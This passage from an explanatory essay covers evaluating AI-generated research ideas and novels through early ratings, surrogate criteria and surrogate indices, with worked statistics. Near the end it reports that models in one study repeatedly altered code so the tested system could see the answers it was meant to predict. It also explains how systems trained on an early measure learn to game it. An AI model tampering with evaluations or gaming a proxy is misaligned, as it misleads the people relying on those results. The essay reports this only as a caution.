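Part of the fall is probably regression to the mean. An extreme score is partly luck, so new reviewers tend to score the idea closer to the average. The AI ideas in the second study happened to have unusually high early scores, averaging 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the two full groups of AI ideas averaged 5.48 and 5.57. The human ideas averaged 4.83, slightly below their full group's 5.10. Measured from the full groups' averages, the AI ideas fell by 1.40 points and the human ideas by 0.32. The AI ideas therefore fell by 1.08 points more than the human ideas, instead of 1.83 points more. Regression to the mean could explain up to two fifths of this gap in effectiveness, but almost none of the gap in novelty.

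Missing practical detail is another likely reason. Reviewers in the first study had complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, chose unsuitable datasets and left out obvious comparisons. One proposal relied on a dataset that didn't exist. Six AI ideas called for people to judge the results, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. A reviewer had said that the analysis with native speakers planned for one of these ideas could be a major contribution. Excluding all six ideas didn't change the conclusion.

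The reviewers' habits probably mattered too. When they rated proposals, an idea's overall score correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Some reviewers explicitly assumed that the method would work. This favours proposals that promise a lot, and reviewers can no longer assume it once there are results. Reviewers of the finished papers nearly always considered the results, and noticed weak experiments and high computing requirements that earlier reviewers had missed.

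The effect of polish on the ratings is harder to assess. The uniform style removed differences in tone, but the AI proposals were still about 30% longer (1,186 words against 902), which may have made them look more thorough. The agent also selected its top ideas with a model judge that Si and his co-authors chose for how well it distinguished accepted conference papers from rejected ones. Such a judge may give higher scores to proposals that look like good papers, whether or not the method works.

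Careless work on the AI ideas is a less likely explanation, because reviewers found the finished projects equally faithful to the original ideas and the code equally good.

Both studies covered only prompting methods, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The final outcome was also another set of ratings, and a method that four or five reviewers like may never be used by anyone else.

### Can models pick the better idea?

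Trained language models may be better than experts at predicting which research ideas will work. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether models could pick the one that had performed better. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, and 77% after it was trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers. On 45 harder pairs, the trained system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five experts.

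Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas from the second study, asking whether each idea had beaten the standard method it was compared with. The system was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%). Someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the skill carries over to new ideas.

A much smaller model can learn the same task. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. But researchers seldom publish methods that fail completely, so both training sets leave out many of the ideas that a predictor would need to reject.

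Records of unsuccessful experiments can help fill that gap. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the measured gains rose from 0.51 without records to 0.77 with records of earlier experiments on the same system. Records from other systems helped less, raising the correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test.

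Agents seem to be less good at choosing among their own ideas. For Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, six models proposed 415 small experiments based on recent papers, ranked them, and gave each a probability of passing a threshold that the agent had set itself. A separate agent then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last. The study scored the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better:

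Brier score = average of (forecast probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it didn't. The agents scored 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the source paper and the short experiment plans, did about as well. An agent's top choice was the most valuable of its five experiments 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first worked about equally well. Only models judged the experiments' value, so the study can't show whether human researchers would choose better.

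### Newer models' ideas

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review that also covers many other tests of research agents, found no later results for either of the two idea studies. The closest newer evidence comes from studies with different designs.

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), Si, Yang and colleagues had models propose improvements to AI training, ran the ideas automatically and gave the results back to the models for the next round. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The best AI idea raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. The other task was to train a small language model quickly. The best AI idea cut the time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes. These were the best of several hundred ideas, found with feedback from earlier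 rounds, so they don't show that a typical idea was good.

In another test, AI agents' ideas seem to have been better than their research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 in model fees. The agents proposed directions close to those in the papers, but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. The papers' authors, who knew that an AI had done the work, rejected both results. A score given after an idea is carried out therefore depends on who carries it out, and a good idea can fail if the researcher is weak.

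*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) returned to blind ratings of written ideas, comparing proposals from six models with human papers published in 2026. On a 100-point scale, the AI proposals scored only 4 points lower for presentation but 20 points lower for expected success. Reviewers in 2024 had slightly favoured AI ideas on expected effectiveness, but the human ideas in that study were quick proposals, while those in *IdeaTaste* had already become finished papers, so the difference doesn't mean that the models got worse. Reviewers also identified 86% of the AI proposals as AI-written, which may have affected their scores.

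Zhong and colleagues also measured how closely each model's ideas matched what researchers later published. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals the lowest ratings, so using matches as an early measure of quality would have ranked the worst-rated model first.

### Prentice's criterion

Medicine has a longer history of replacing slow outcomes with early measures, such as tumour size for survival. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict rule for when this is safe. Let T be the true outcome, S the early measure and Z the treatment. The central condition is

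P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The early measure must predict the outcome, as *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, explains. Once that measure is known, learning which treatment a patient received must not change the prediction.

In practice, researchers often check four things: the treatment must improve the early measure, it must improve the final outcome, the two must be correlated, and the treatment's effect on the outcome must stop being statistically significant after adjusting for the early measure. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applied these checks to a drug for multiple sclerosis, with relapses in the first year as the early measure and lasting disability at two years as the outcome. In a small trial, an early measure can pass the last check simply because there isn't enough data for the remaining effect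 to be significant.

The criterion is very hard to meet. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it "probably unrealistic", and *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials*, a review of cancer trials, describes it as scientifically sound but rarely achievable.

For the research ideas, the "treatment" is whether an AI or a human came up with the idea. If early ratings met Prentice's criterion, AI and human ideas with the same early score would do equally well later. The AI ideas started 1.2 points ahead on effectiveness but finished 0.7 behind. This suggests that the source mattered in ways the early score didn't capture, although the final difference alone could be due to chance.

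### The surrogate index

A single early measure rarely captures everything, but several together may come close. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang combine them into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the outcome learned from past cases. The evaluator first collects past works whose early measures and outcomes are both known, and estimates

index(s) = E[outcome | early measures = s]

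This is the average outcome of past works with early measures s. The evaluator then takes the early measures of each new work, looks up its index, and averages over the group:

predicted average for a system = (1/n) × Σᵢ index(sᵢ)

Here n is the number of works by the system, and sᵢ stands for the early measures of work i. The index can also include facts known in advance, such as a novel's genre.

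Suppose that past novels which most test readers finished sold 5,000 copies on average, and the rest sold 500. Most test readers finish half of system A's novels and 30% of system B's. The predictions are

A: 0.5 × 5,000 + 0.5 × 500 = 2,750 copies

B: 0.3 × 5,000 + 0.7 × 500 = 1,850 copies

The method can require much less data and time because it excludes the luck that affects sales after the test reading. If the sales of single novels have a standard deviation of 10,000 copies, detecting this difference of 900 from actual sales would take about 1,940 novels from each system. With the index it would take about 90, assuming the averages of 5,000 and 500 are exactly right.

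*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. In plain words, they are:

- The comparison between the systems is fair. For example, both wrote novels for the same briefs, and neither set had better editors.
- The early measures capture everything about the choice of system that affects the outcome. This is Prentice's condition again.
- The link between early measures and outcomes is the same for the new works as it was for the past ones.

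Companies that run online experiments often use a much simpler version. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes multiplying the short-run effect on a measure by a conversion factor to estimate the long-run effect on the same measure, so the third assumption depends on that one factor.

### How the link can break

The link between test results and later success may be different for AI work than for the human work in the past data. Suppose readers finish system A's novels but seldom recommend them, because the plots resemble those of many other AI novels. The novels that pass the test then sell only 2,000 copies each, and A's true average is 1,250 (0.5 × 2,000 + 0.5 × 500). If the link in the past data still holds for system B, B has the higher average, although the index ranked A first. *StoryScope* found this kind of plot similarity between AI stories.

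The research ideas show how an evaluator could make this mistake. The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell from 6.0 to 4.1 after the ideas were carried out, while the human ideas' scores barely changed on average. An evaluator who relied on the human average might have expected the AI ideas to stay at 6.0. An index properly fitted to the human ideas would have come closer. It would have predicted about 4.8 for nearly any idea, including the AI ones, because early and late scores were almost unrelated among the human ideas.

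Experiments on AI training give a clearer example of a link that doesn't carry over from one system to another. Wang, Liu and their co-authors studied a variation on Muon, a method for adjusting a model during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other systems, so a simple statistical method predicted that this one would improve the study's measure by 0.018. But the new system already used Muon, and the change worsened the measure by 0.036.

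Past data can also mislead if something else caused both the early result and the outcome. Large publishers may edit novels well, which keeps test readers interested, and also advertise them heavily. Some of the 5,000 copies would then come from advertising, so a self-published AI novel that readers finish would sell fewer. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden causes lead to overestimates. In the worst case, a change improves the early measure but harms the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

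Training a system to raise an early measure can make that measure a worse predictor of sales, even if it was reliable at first. Suppose a developer rewards a system whenever test readers finish a novel, and the system learns to end every chapter on a cliffhanger. The share of novels that readers finish rises from 50% to 80%, so the predicted average rises to 4,100 copies. But if the extra 30% are novels that would have failed before, and they still sell only 500 copies each, the true average remains 2,750. Simulated profit has the same weakness as a predictor of real profit, since an agent can learn to exploit the simulator's rules.

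Si, Yang and their co-authors saw a related problem when they trained a model with the results of its own experiments as the reward. The model's ideas improved on average, but its best idea did not, because the model settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to carry out. The higher average would mislead someone hoping for a discovery. In early versions of the study, models also repeatedly changed the code so that the system being tested had access to the text it was supposed to predict.

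### Following a random sample

An evaluator can check the index by following some works to their real outcomes. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) did this with customers' revenue. After the first month, the effect estimated from the surrogate index was indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. By contrast, choosing how to treat customers based on their revenue in the first one to six months, without an index, was not detectably better than the company's existing policy.

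When the outcomes don't match the predictions, the followed sample can also correct them:

corrected average = average prediction for all works + average of (actual − predicted) in the sample

Suppose that system A has written 1,000 novels with an average prediction of 2,750 copies, and the evaluator publishes 100 of them at random. Of these, 55 are novels that most test readers had finished, so the sample's average prediction is 2,975. The 100 novels sell 2,125 copies on average, 850 fewer than predicted. Subtracting 850 from 2,750 gives a corrected estimate of 1,900 for all 1,000 novels. If the early measure predicts sales well, this estimate is more useful than the average sales in the sample, because it allows for the slightly lucky draw. If the early measure barely predicts sales, the average sales in the sample are the better estimate.

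The sample has to be random and include works that did badly on the early measure. A publisher that released only the novels test readers liked would never learn whether the others would sell just as well. Kanke avoided this problem by attempting every experiment, and the second study of research ideas avoided it by drawing ideas at random.

The number of works to follow depends on how much luck affects the outcome. Following 43 research projects was enough to reveal a large difference because reviewers' scores vary by only a few points. Book sales vary far more. With a standard deviation of 10,000 copies, the average error in a sample of 100 novels is uncertain by about ±1,960 copies, so a shortfall of 850 could easily be due to chance. Following 1,000 novels would reduce the uncertainty to about ±620. Checking a less extreme outcome, such as the share of novels that sell at least 1,000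 copies, requires fewer novels. A sample of 100 measures that share to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to notice if novels expected to sell moderately well hardly sell at all.
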